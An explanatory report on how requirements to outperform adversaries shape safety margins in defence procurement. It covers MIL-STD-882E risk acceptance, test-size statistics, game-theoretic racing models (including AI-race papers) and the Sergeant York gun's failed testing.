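# How requirements to outperform adversaries shape safety margins in defence procurement

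## What relative-advantage requirements and safety margins are

Defence procurement involves deciding what equipment armed forces need, paying companies to develop and build it, and testing it before soldiers, sailors and aircrew depend on it. Much of it resembles any other large public purchase, except that an adversary is trying to defeat the product. A well-maintained bridge will still carry its design load after ten years, but a missile that outranges every rival in 2026 may be outranged by 2030, even though nothing in it has changed.

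Buyers write two kinds of demand. A relative-advantage requirement sets a pass mark based on what an adversary has or will probably have, while an absolute standard, such as a maximum accident probability, applies regardless of any rival. The safety margin is the distance a buyer keeps between a system's expected behaviour and unacceptable harm, including the evidence the buyer demands that the distance is real. A buyer can therefore shrink the margin without changing the weapon, by asking for fewer tests or by carrying on after an unexplained failure. Only the records of particular programmes can show whether competition with a rival leads buyers to do this, or whether budgets, deadlines and contractors have more influence.

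### From a military need to a written requirement

An American requirement usually starts as a gap between what a force must be able to do and what it can do now. Staff officers turn the gap into numbers in a capability development document, which applies throughout the weapon's design. The most important numbers are the key performance parameters, which must all be measurable and testable, according to the *Key Performance Parameter* entry in AcqNotes, an online reference for procurement staff. Each parameter has a threshold, the minimum below which the weapon is of doubtful use, and an objective, the better value that users would like if it comes at a reasonable price. The programme manager can bargain over values between the two.

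According to AcqNotes, planners weigh the maturity of the technology, the available money and the schedule before they set either value. A threshold is therefore a compromise from the start, and a modest one does not prove that planners thought the rival was weak.

Information about the adversary comes from intelligence analysts, who write a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report for a major programme. AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)* describes this report as the authoritative threat assessment, normally for one specific programme. The analysts assemble it from standing modules on foreign capabilities and explain how each module relates to the weapon. The weapon is compared with the threat likely at initial operational capability, the date when a first unit can use it. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which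 audits for Congress, put the average time to deliver a new American weapon system at 12 years. An estimate of a rival's arsenal that far ahead can be too high or too low.

The Department of Defense uses critical intelligence parameters to guard against serious errors in its threat forecasts. Its *ISTAAF Guidebook* (2021), a guide to intelligence support for procurement, describes these parameters. They are features of the foreign threat, such as a missile's range or a radar's frequency, that the American weapon's usefulness depends on. Each has a stated limit. If analysts learn that the rival has passed the limit, or is about to, they report a breach, and the office that sponsored the requirement must reconsider it. The office can raise the threshold, change the design or tactics, or keep the weapon as it is and accept the shortfall.

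### One missile, two requirements

A military might want to buy a truck-mounted missile for sinking warships off a coast. Analysts expect the rival's ships to carry a missile with a range of 200 kilometres by 2034. The buyer wants crews to fire from outside that range, so the requirements document sets a threshold range of 220 kilometres and an objective of 300. This is a relative-advantage requirement. The same document limits the chance that a rocket motor ignites without a firing command to less than one in a million for each missile over its service life. This is an absolute standard, because the limit doesn't depend on the rival's capabilities.

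Suppose that in 2030 the rival tests a ship's missile with a range of 260 kilometres. That range was a critical intelligence parameter, so the requirement is reopened, and 220 kilometres is no longer enough. Engineers think a more energetic propellant could extend their own missile's range to 280 kilometres. The limit on accidental ignition is unchanged, but the evidence for meeting it came from the old motor and must be gathered again for the new one. The army also now wants the missile sooner.

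Relative-advantage requirements and safety margins look alike on paper. A reader who cannot see the threat report, which is normally secret, cannot tell that a requirement of 220 kilometres was set to exceed a rival's 200. Most requirements documents also combine ranges and detection distances derived from the threat with limits on accidents, noise or radiation. Wording alone seldom shows which kind of requirement governed a programme. Better evidence comes from what officials waived, postponed or paid to keep when the two conflicted.

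### Setting a safety margin: MIL-STD-882E

American defence programmes manage the risk of accidents under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard. It dates from May 2012, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a September 2023 revision as the current text. Slides presented to NDIA, the American defence industry's association, set out the standard's eight steps. A programme plans its safety work, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, and identifies ways to reduce it. Engineers then reduce the risk and verify the reduction, an official accepts the remaining risk, and the programme manages it for the rest of the system's life.

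Risk here has two parts. Severity runs from Catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million) through Critical and Marginal to Negligible, which covers injuries that cost no working day and losses under $100,000. Probability runs from Frequent, at least one chance in ten over the life of an item, down to Improbable, less than one in a million. A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training or warning labels can earn it. The two parts meet in this matrix:

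| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
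| Improbable (E): less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A 2005 briefing to NDIA traced the one-in-a-million line between rows to the munitions world, where that probability had seemed too small to reach. A committee then jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million because it had too few levels to divide by ten at each step.

Each cell determines which official must formally accept the risk, meaning decide to field or operate a system with a known remaining hazard. Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, the service's top procurement executive accepts High risks, the program executive officer, who runs a group of programmes, accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. A representative of the users must also agree in writing to High and Serious risks. Under the standard's previous edition, officials accepted the risk that remained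 after engineers had applied or exhausted every remedy. According to slides shown to NDIA, the Pentagon began in March 2007 to require acceptance before any people, equipment or the environment were exposed to the hazard, which covers test crews too.

For the imaginary missile, the hazard is a stray current that ignites the motor while a crew is loading it. This could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. Analysis puts the chance at 2 in 10,000 per missile over its life, so the probability is Remote. The matrix codes this combination as 1D, a Serious risk, so the decision to accept it goes to the programme executive officer. The standard prefers removing the hazard by design. If that isn't possible, the remaining options, in order of preference, are reducing the risk by design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and protective gear. If the engineers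 add a shielded connector and a mechanical lock on the igniter, and the chance falls to 1 in 2 million, the code becomes 1E. The risk is then Medium, and the programme manager can accept it.

The bands are so wide that a large improvement can leave the rating unchanged. If the remedy had cut the chance of ignition only a hundredfold, to 2 in a million, the risk would still be rated 1D and Serious. The probabilities are also per item, so an army that buys 5,000 of the unimproved missiles should expect one accidental ignition over the life of the stock (5,000 × 0.0002 = 1), even though the hazard is classed as Remote.

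When a series of trials produces no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is about three divided by the number of trials. To show a rate below one in a million by testing alone, the buyer would need about three million missile lifetimes without an ignition, which is impossible in practice. Engineers instead list every cause they can think of, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. An unexplained failure, one whose root cause is still unknown when the decision to continue is taken, therefore weakens the overall estimate more than its frequency suggests. If one motor ignites on a test stand and the investigators cannot find out why, the list is missing a cause, and the engineers know that the one-in-a-million figure is based on an incomplete list.

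Software fits this scheme badly because a faulty program fails every time the right conditions occur, and nobody can estimate beforehand how often that will be. The standard therefore replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has. The top category covers software that can cause harm on its own before a person can step in, and the bottom category covers software with no bearing on safety. The category and the severity together determine how much analysis and testing the code requires.

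An official of sufficient rank may accept even a High risk. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* describes the aim as removing hazards where possible and minimising the rest, and the formal definition of system safety is framed as achieving acceptable risk within the constraints of effectiveness, suitability, time and cost. A death counts as Catastrophic whatever a rival is building, but the official deciding whether to accept a risk can take the rival into account. For example, a general who believes that a war is two years off can accept a risk partly for that reason.

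Labels also vary locally. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a May 2026 supplement for its Arnold test centre in Tennessee, combines the standard's Medium and Low risks under the label "Low", so an improbable death, a Medium risk in the standard, is Low at Arnold. A squadron commander or director approves Low risks, and staff review them every three years or when the system changes. The standard itself may change. DeLuca (2024) reported in a briefing on plans for a successor that a working group had counted 62 gaps in it.

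### What the tests measure

In developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the programme office check the design against its specification, mostly under controlled conditions, and look for faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the system under realistic combat conditions. An independent Pentagon office, which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational testing, and by law a major programme may not go beyond a low initial rate of production until that testing is finished.

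The services run the trials themselves. The news article *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) identifies the primary test agencies of the three military departments as the Air Force Test Center, the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force.

Operational testers assess a weapon's effectiveness and its suitability. A weapon is effective if typical users can do the mission with it against the expected threat. For the coastal missile, that means hitting ships that jam its seeker and shoot back. A weapon is suitable if a unit can operate and maintain it in the field. The missile's launchers must start on a cold morning, the army's own mechanics must be able to repair them, and a tired crew must be able to reload them in the rain. The Pentagon counts safety as part of suitability, along with reliability and maintenance,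 so a finding that a weapon is effective doesn't show how often it will hurt its own crew.

The two kinds of requirement apply to different parts of this work. A test of effectiveness needs a stand-in for the enemy, such as a target drone or a captured radar, and becomes harder to pass as the enemy improves. Most evidence about accidents comes from developmental tests and the analysis under MIL-STD-882E, which depend little on the enemy. A programme under pressure to catch a rival could in principle cut either the effectiveness tests or the safety work. It could also skip the operational test altogether and find out in the first war whether the system works.

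### The end of the joint requirements process

For 22 years, American military requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018) sets out its procedures. The services wrote the requirements documents, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council validated them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) describes the council as the services' vice chiefs under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered an end to the system on 20 August 2025.

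The order *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), in a version dated 7 November, returns most requirements to the individual services. The council now ranks the joint force's main operational problems every year. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board picks problems from the top of that list and recommends funding for them from a special reserve, while a new engineering office runs experiments with industry on possible solutions. A service's document counts as a joint requirement only if the vice chairman signs a memorandum giving a legal reason, and the Joint Staff then has 15 days to rule on it.

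Feinberg and Hegseth said the change was needed because credible deterrence requires faster fielding, and every organisation is to be judged by whether it speeds up delivery. The services are to give procurement staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost, and to remove reviews and certifications that add little. The order does not use the word "safety", but it also does not change MIL-STD-882E or the rules on who accepts risk. Rivals still influence procurement, but more through how soon a weapon is needed than through how well it must perform. A missile with a range of 200 kilometres that is ready next year may now be chosen over one with a range of 220 kilometres that is ready in four years.

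The replacement for JCIDS took effect on 15 January 2026. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of slides from the military health research meeting MHSRS, compares the two systems. The services now handle certifications that were mandatory under JCIDS, including one that the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate used to run. The slides also give the timetable for urgent needs as of January 2026. In an ongoing conflict, officials had 15 days to validate a need, one year to field a first capability and two years to field it in full. For an expected conflict, the limits were 45 days, two years and three years. To gain this speed, the Pentagon accepted compromises in training and in how well units could sustain the equipment, both of which testers count under suitability.

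The services are still writing their own new rules. In its December 2026 review, GAO found that their plans made too little use of iterative development and did not grant weapon portfolio managers full authority to make trade-offs, partly because the services hesitated to give it up.

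## How a rival's progress changes the risk a buyer will accept

A buyer with a working prototype can field it now or test it for T more months. Each month of waiting causes harm, c, because the troops lack the weapon. Testing reduces expected accident harm by B, because engineers find and fix some of the faults. The buyer should field the weapon now if c × T is greater than B, and keep testing if it is smaller. The break-even delay is B divided by c.

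### The break-even rule with numbers

For the coastal missile from the previous section, the risks of delay and of a fault can both be measured in expected deaths. Analysts put the chance of war at 1 in 2,000 in any month and expect the missile to save 400 lives in that war, so each month without it adds 0.2 expected deaths. Engineers see a one-in-four chance that the motor has an undiscovered fault that would kill 20 people over the life of the stock, or 5 expected deaths. They think every three months of testing would halve the remaining risk. A year of testing would then prevent about 4.7 expected deaths, while a year without the missile would add 2.4, so the buyer should test.

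The analysts then learn that the rival's new warships will be ready early, and they raise the chance of war to 1 in 500 a month. Waiting would now lose an expected 0.8 lives a month, or 9.6 over the year, about twice as many as the testing would save. The buyer should field the weapon at once, even though nobody has learned anything new about the motor.

That answer depends on comparing a full year of testing with none at all. Early tests usually find more than late ones, and a buyer who compares one quarter at a time gets a different result:

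| Quarter of testing | Deaths prevented | Cost of waiting, rival distant | Cost of waiting, rival close |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Second | 1.25 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 0.31 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The buyer should test for nine months when the rival is distant, and even when the rival is close, three months of testing are still marginally worthwhile. News about a rival can also give the buyer less reason to hurry. If the rival's new ships outrange the coastal missile and would sink most of its launchers, the missile might save 50 lives instead of 400, so delaying it would do less harm.

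In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the same month-by-month comparison to competing AI companies. Gan defines the hurdle as the minimum reduction in hazard for which a company will accept another month of delay. In the main example, three racing companies turn down a delay that would cut their cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for one another's losses would explain a hurdle of only 0.0075, and the contest to finish first accounts for the rest. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so the elevenfold gap is an illustration rather than a measurement.

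### When nobody knows either number

Real estimates are far less precise than these. If c could be anything from 0.02 to 2 lives a month, and B anything from 0.5 to 50 lives, the break-even delay lies somewhere between a week and 200 years. That range is too wide for the rule to settle the decision, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. More testing narrows the range for B but not for c, which rests on judgements about a war that may never happen.

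The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo assumes that the risks of moving slowly are the greater ones. At a Harvard student debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026), one team defended the government's approach by arguing that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk. The opposing team replied that speed does not produce security by itself.

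The opposite approach is to set a limit on accidents in advance, regardless of what the rival does. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue for this and cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power equal to the risks of everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. This precedent is weaker than it seems, because a country would not lose a war for lack of a power station. A fixed limit does stop officials from recalculating the acceptable risk each time an alarming threat report arrives, but it will sometimes hold back a weapon even when going without it leads to more deaths than its faults would.

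### What each pass mark costs in trials

The benefit of testing depends on how much a trial can prove, and some pass marks are much more expensive to check than others.

The simplest test allows no failures. If a missile's true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. For 90 per cent confidence that reliability is at least R, the buyer needs a run so long that a worse missile would manage it less than one time in ten. That gives

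n ≥ ln(0.10) ÷ ln(R).

For R = 0.90 the formula gives 21.9, so 22 trials are needed, and for R = 0.99 it gives 229.1, so 230 are needed. One failure raises the totals to 38 and 388. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), slides from the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes an absolute standard that required the core systems of the Littoral Combat Ship to have a 0.80 probability of completing a 30-day mission without failure. Showing this at 90 per cent confidence would take 11 missions without failure, or 330 days, by the same formula.

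A fixed mark for performance needs more care, because a good missile can have a bad week. Say the mark is a 70 per cent hit rate. The buyer wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a missile that only just reaches 70, and an 80 per cent chance of passing one whose true rate is 80. The spread of results around a true rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). The pass line must lie 1.645 of these spreads above 0.70 and 0.842 of them below 0.80, so

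0.10 = (1.645 × √0.21 + 0.842 × √0.16) ÷ √n.

This gives n = 119, or about 120 trials.

Now replace the fixed mark with a comparison system whose true hit rate is also 70 per cent. Nobody knows that rate beforehand, so testers must estimate it too, and the uncertainties of the two estimates add together:

0.10 = (1.645 + 0.842) × √((0.16 + 0.21) ÷ n).

The buyer needs about 230 trials of each system, or 460 in all, nearly four times as many as for the fixed mark. If the comparison system improves to 75 per cent, the gap halves and the buyer needs about 860 trials of each to show that the new weapon is better, because a smaller difference takes more evidence to detect.

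| What the buyer wants to show | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% reliability, 90% confidence, no failures | 22 |
| 99% reliability, 90% confidence, no failures | 230 |
| A true 80% hit rate beats a fixed 70% mark | about 120 |
| A true 80% hit rate beats a comparison system at 70% | about 230 on each side |
| A true 80% hit rate beats a comparison system at 75% | about 860 on each side |

SARS's *Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter of the British defence reliability manual, describes the two possible mistakes as risks to the producer, whose good product may fail, and to the consumer, who may accept a bad one. The two sides must agree on both risks when they plan the test. In the United States, DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* says that the operational testing office has no default values for these risks and that each programme must justify its own. The values can therefore be bargained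 over when a programme is under pressure. If a hurried programme cuts the 120 trials to 40 and keeps the 5 per cent limit, a missile with a true hit rate of 80 per cent will fail more often than it passes. The contractor can then fairly complain, and the easiest remedy is to loosen the limit.

A relative-advantage requirement does not always lead to the expensive kind of test. The coastal missile's range of 220 kilometres came from a threat report, but testers can check it like any other fixed number. The Army's Stryker armoured vehicle had to pass both kinds of test in a single trial. According to a letter from the National Academies, which reviewed the test plan, the trial had to show whether a brigade with Strykers performed better than a light infantry brigade, and whether the vehicle met its own requirements. The operational testing office also planned to compare the F-35A with the older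 A-10 at supporting ground troops. In both cases the competitor was American, so a win would show that the new equipment improves on the old, but not whether it beats the rival's.

The National Academies' *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* notes that planners usually expect the new system to win such a comparison, so the test mostly confirms what they already believe. The Army's design rules for the Stryker trial also excluded extra trials in conditions where earlier tests had found problems with either force. The Stryker trial was therefore better suited to estimating average performance than to examining known weaknesses.

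### Cuts on both sides

The break-even rule treats the rival's schedule as fixed, but the rival has a schedule of its own and may be doing the same sum. Say that a one-year lead is worth 9.6 lives to whichever side has it and costs the other side as many, and that skipping a year of tests costs 4.7 lives in accidents. The buyer's results, in lives, are:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
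| **Buyer tests** | 0 | −9.6 |
| **Buyer skips tests** | +4.9 | −4.7 |

The buyer gains by skipping the tests whether or not the rival skips them, and the same is true for the rival. If both skip them, each fields its weapon a year early and neither gains a lead. The only net result is that both forces operate a more dangerous weapon.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real races have this form, arguing that governments overestimate what winning would bring and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If the rival would have kept testing unless provoked, a buyer who cuts tests causes both sides to cut them when both could have kept testing. But a rival who is skipping tests anyway will not stop because the buyer is careful. In Gan's model, one company's restraint only partly slows its competitors, and a rule that binds all of them lowers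 the risk much more.

### Whether a closer race is more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI, and offers the model for other races with a large prize for finishing first. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the project succeeds, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

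If the teams know one another's capabilities, a closer race is more dangerous, because the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Call the lead Δ, the leader's safety s and the enmity between the teams e. The second team can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger. At an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 with a lead of 0.3, but only 0.17 with a lead of 0.1.

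More information can also raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability or both teams'. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance is zero if neither knows any capability, 56 per cent if each knows only its own and 42 per cent if each knows both. Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three cases, while making private capabilities public reduces it only at the lower enmity.

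Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a lottery in which a higher score only improves the odds. They call the strength of that effect decisiveness. Two states that know they are level will cut safety drastically if a small lead almost guarantees victory. They gain less from cutting it when luck matters more, so a close race can then be fairly safe. The model also lets the loser's weapon cause disasters, which suits arms races because both sides usually end up fielding a weapon. Each state then has less to gain from its own caution. If both weapons count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know no one's capabilities choose only 55 per cent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's weapon could cause a disaster, provided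 that level was below the maximum.

A buyer can also misjudge a rival's progress. Emery-Xu and his colleagues cite the late 1950s, when the U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By the time American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode shows that an imagined lead can speed up a programme, but these figures don't show which tests the Air Force gave up to build its missiles.

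In both models, states choose only once. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), they can wait and learn. Each state's knowledge rises through three levels, and the technology is entirely safe only at the third. In every period a state can wait, field the most capable version it can build, or field a less capable version that it understands better. The technology can be safer when rivals are equally advanced than when one is behind. If a laggard badly wants to win and its crude version has a fair chance of working, it will field that version before understanding it. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it knows well. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of disaster per attempt is 11 per cent for a version at the limit of a state's knowledge and 1 per cent for a version one level below.

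The result reverses when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have a chance. The laggard then waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. A defence buyer therefore can't judge the danger from the size of the gap alone. It also depends on how much the laggard fears losing and whether it has something half-ready that might work.

Stafford and colleagues found that making a weapon safer can backfire too. In an example with low enmity, both states always fielded their most capable version when its risk of disaster was below about 17 per cent per attempt. Above about 20 per cent, neither fielded an immature version while one of them was behind. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore tempt both to field a version they had been holding back.

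Newer models differ on whether the size of a shared disaster restrains rivals. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. If a failure by either side would ruin both equally, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's failure, so the loss from ruin counts against both waiting and acting, and cancels out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get the opposite result for large risks. In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The leader can reduce the danger by pausing, and when the risk is high enough, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. The answer therefore depends on whether one side can make the disaster less likely by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh add that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its competitor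 notices, and military programmes are usually secret.

For most weapons, the cancellation in Tan's model does not arise. A motor that ignites during loading, for example, kills the buyer's own soldiers, and Tan finds that a loss falling only on the side that deploys restores caution. But it may not restore enough. When Stafford and colleagues reran their model with accidents that harm only the state fielding the weapon, competition still led both states to take more risk than either would have taken alone.

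Experimental evidence is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose between safe development, which moved them forward one step a round, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 per cent. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risk, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The participants were not procurement officials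 and their choices put no lives at risk, but if officials behave in the same way, a rival's visible actions will affect them more than the accident estimate.

### Whether an unreliable weapon gives any advantage

The best objection to this reasoning is that cutting tests gains nothing, because a weapon that fails in battle gives no advantage. A force that wants to beat its rival will therefore insist on testing. Khlaaf and Myers West make a version of this argument about military AI, warning that lower safety thresholds could produce systems that make tactical mistakes and that adversaries can exploit, leaving the United States weaker against China.

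The reply is strong for failures that reduce combat performance, and the break-even rule can take it into account. With the rival close, fielding the coastal missile a year early saved 9.6 lives. If only half of the untested missiles would work, that falls to 4.8, almost exactly the number that the year of testing would save by reducing accidents. Testing would also raise the share of missiles that work, which favours waiting.

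Armed forces nevertheless field a great deal of unreliable equipment. A 2015 assessment by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that only about half of the systems under Pentagon oversight met their reliability requirements, and that this had been true for years. The causes included too little developmental testing and a failure to fix serious problems that early tests had revealed. Some of the requirements were unrealistic, so a system that missed them was not always useless. But the wish to win had evidently not been enough to make programmes fix known problems. A launcher's breakdowns are a nuisance in peacetime and have serious consequences only if there is a war.

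The reply is much weaker for failures that mainly harm crews, allies or civilians. In an accidental ignition, the army loses one missile out of 5,000 and perhaps the crew loading it. The other 4,999 are as deadly to the rival's ships as before, so a commander who cares only about relative advantage has almost no reason to delay fielding the missile over such a fault. Stafford and colleagues mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the military rapidly changed its aircraft. Nobody can tell from that total how many deaths slower fielding would have prevented, but the losses did not stop the United States from winning the air war.

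Some failures that harm people also reduce military performance. Crews who distrust a weapon use it less, and an ally whose aircraft it shoots down may refuse to fight alongside it. This loss of performance usually appears only after the weapon is in service and an accident has happened.

Safety also costs more to prove than performance. Twenty-two successful firings can show that a missile works nine times in ten, and a force that wants to win has every reason to pay for them. No affordable series of trials can show that the missile meets the one-in-a-million limit on accidental ignition, and such an ignition would hardly affect the outcome of a battle.

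## The Sergeant York gun, cancelled after tests against the threat

The U.S. Army ordered 146 Sergeant York guns before it had tested one in a realistic battle, even though commanders who want to win have good reason to check that a weapon works. The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD (Division Air Defense), was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to travel with armoured units and shoot down the planes and helicopters attacking them. The programme began in February 1977. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it on 27 August 1985, when the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns.

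### A range taken from the enemy

The Army's existing anti-aircraft gun, the 20-millimetre Vulcan, was 15 years old and could not keep up with the new M1 tank. A Department of the Army case study for its lawyers (1988) traces the programme to the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which showed how much armoured columns needed protection from low-flying aircraft. The war also demonstrated the capability of a Soviet vehicle with four radar-directed cannons, and the United States had no equivalent. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile account of the programme, accepted that the Army needed a new anti-aircraft weapon.

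The new gun had to hit targets four kilometres away, because planners thought enemy aircraft could not attack effectively from farther away. This was a relative-advantage requirement, although the contract gave it as a plain number. The gun also had to open fire within eight seconds of a target's appearance. A shell needs about seven seconds to fly four kilometres, so a gun that met both requirements could hit a helicopter that showed itself for 15 seconds.

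The range made the gun more complicated. According to European Stars and Stripes (1985), it required large 40-millimetre shells, which the gun could fire at only 600 a minute, against up to 3,000 for the Vulcan. To compensate, the designers used shells that burst near the target and cost more than $200 each. The Army also wanted the gun to work in any weather, so the gun needed radar, lasers and a computer, which by several estimates added as much as $2 million to a price of $6.5 million.

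### Production before testing

The Army hoped to field the gun in six and a half years, while comparable weapons took about 12 years, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the main official review of the programme. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics each had 29 months to build prototypes from proven parts, including an old tank chassis and a fighter aircraft's radar. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade away any of 43 others to save money. Ford, for example, left out night vision. The Army supervised the companies mainly through a two-day design review every quarter.

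Ford won the contract in May 1981, although by most accounts its prototype had hit nine targets and General Dynamics' had hit 19. The contract gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices. Each option fell due on a set date, whether or not the gun had passed its tests. The Army deliberately ran development and production concurrently, and put off tests of durability, cold-weather operation and electromagnetic interference until after production had begun.

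The first option fell due in May 1982. Three months earlier, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) had warned that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun's potential. A short test that winter had shown that Ford had not corrected all the faults found in the competition. The Army bought the first 50 guns anyway. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that officials had presented developmental test results as operational test results, and had not waited for complete data, due in November, because the option would have lapsed.

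According to the Department of the Army case study, the Pentagon defended the decision by arguing that engineers had identified remedies, that a new air defence gun was urgently needed, and that delay would forfeit the savings in the contract. The adversary's threat therefore helped to justify buying before testing. But the May deadline came from the contract, and GAO concluded that the favourable prices had pushed officials to keep to the schedule despite serious technical problems.

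A seven-month reliability test went no better. On a 50-mile road run the radar fire control was unreliable, and in a cold chamber the computer behaved erratically below 25 degrees Fahrenheit (−4°C) and the hydraulics leaked. After three attempts the Army's test agencies declared the prototype unfit for testing. The project manager and Ford then ran a smaller test themselves. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that the testers had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles, but fired about 3,600 and drove less than 300. The summary sent to Congress noted only that they had done less than planned. In January 1983 GAO urged the Army to confirm the gun's reliability before using the next option, but the Army bought another 96.

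### Faults in the radar and fire control

The radar came from a fighter and found targets by their movement. It could detect an aircraft in flight, but a hovering helicopter hardly moves, and the software could never distinguish one from the trees and hills around it. The computer that aimed the gun had to predict where an aircraft would be when the shells arrived, but it could not predict a turn. According to the Department of the Army case study, a human gunner can predict a turn better by watching the wing flaps.

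In a trial in July 1984, the gun took 10 to 11 seconds to react to hovering targets and 11 to 19 seconds to react to aeroplanes. Its shells needed another seven seconds to reach a helicopter four kilometres away, so they would have arrived after 17 or 18 seconds, too late to hit one that had dropped behind a hill after 15 seconds.

One failure endangered bystanders. According to a journalist's account repeated in the case study, the gun swung towards the reviewing stand as soon as its computer was activated at a demonstration for American and British officers in February 1982. Ford's programme manager blamed water that had got into the electronics when someone washed the vehicle the day before. The journalist asked whether it ever rained in central Europe. Either the gun was unsafe in wet weather or the cause of the failure was unknown, yet production began three months after the demonstration.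 Officials knew about most of the programme's other faults and expected Ford to fix them in time.

### The 1985 tests

In early 1984 the Pentagon's research chief told the Army not to use its third option until it had solid test results. The July trial was inconclusive, so Weinberger ordered larger tests. Engineers checked production guns against the contract from December 1984 to May 1985, and soldiers used them in simulated battles from April to June. GAO reported these results:

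| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract specifications met | 163 | 141 |
| Hours between failures, power and actuation subsystem | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time available for operations | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour | 2 hours |

If failures come at a constant rate, a gun that averages 37 hours between them has a 52 per cent chance of getting through a day without one. At 21 hours, the chance falls to 32 per cent. The availability figure also leaves out delays from waiting for spare parts and paperwork. Army evaluators estimated that with these delays included, the gun would have been ready only 33 per cent of the time.

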